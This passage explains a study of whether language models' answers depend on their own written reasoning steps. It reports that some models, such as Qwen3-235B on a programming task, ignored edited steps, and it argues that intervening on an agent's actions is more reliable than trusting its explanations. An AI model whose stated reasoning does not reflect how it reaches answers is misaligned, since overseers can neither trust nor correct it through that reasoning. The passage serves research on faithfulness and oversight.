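Comparing the first two percentages shows that editing the steps made answers less consistent with them in three tasks and more consistent in the fourth. This comparison is fairer than the one Somov and colleagues emphasise, between the first and last percentages. That gap can never be negative, because a model must pass both tests to count in the last column.

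The programming task gives the clearest evidence that a model ignored its written steps. The answers of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, fitted its own steps 74% of the time but fitted edited steps only 17% of the time. It could apparently work out the output directly from the program, which was still in the prompt. On the chemistry task, its answers fitted the original and edited checklists equally often, at 83%.

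Models generally followed edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that removed one, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to repair an answer by correcting its reasoning. But part of the difference may be because the researchers could remove mistakes only where the model had made them, and those cases were probably harder.

Some models also failed because they could not calculate the answer from the steps. In another experiment, a model only had to pass its steps to a tool that did the calculation, and in most cases models were then about as consistent after the edit as before it. Telling the models more firmly to rely on the edited steps had mixed results, while training them to do so usually helped. All 12 were open models, and the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so current models that reason at length before answering may behave differently.

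If a model's answer does not depend on a step it wrote, that step is not an intermediate value of the computation, and correcting it cannot locate the error. Suppose a model writes that a variable holds 4 when it should hold 5, and then gives a wrong output. An investigator changes the 4 to 5, and the output stays the same. In the two-step pipeline, an unchanged output would have shown that the later step was faulty. But if the model never used the written 4, then the 4 had no connection to the output, like the values in Cheney's table of constants. No later step received the correction, and the error could be anywhere in the computation that produced the answer.

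An investigator can check whether a written value affects the answer by changing it to several others, including wrong ones, and seeing whether the answer changes as it should. Intervening on an agent's actions is usually more reliable than intervening on its explanations. When an agent calls a tool to refund 20 euros, the tool uses that number, so overriding it changes the refund. The agent's stated reason for the refund may not have influenced the amount.
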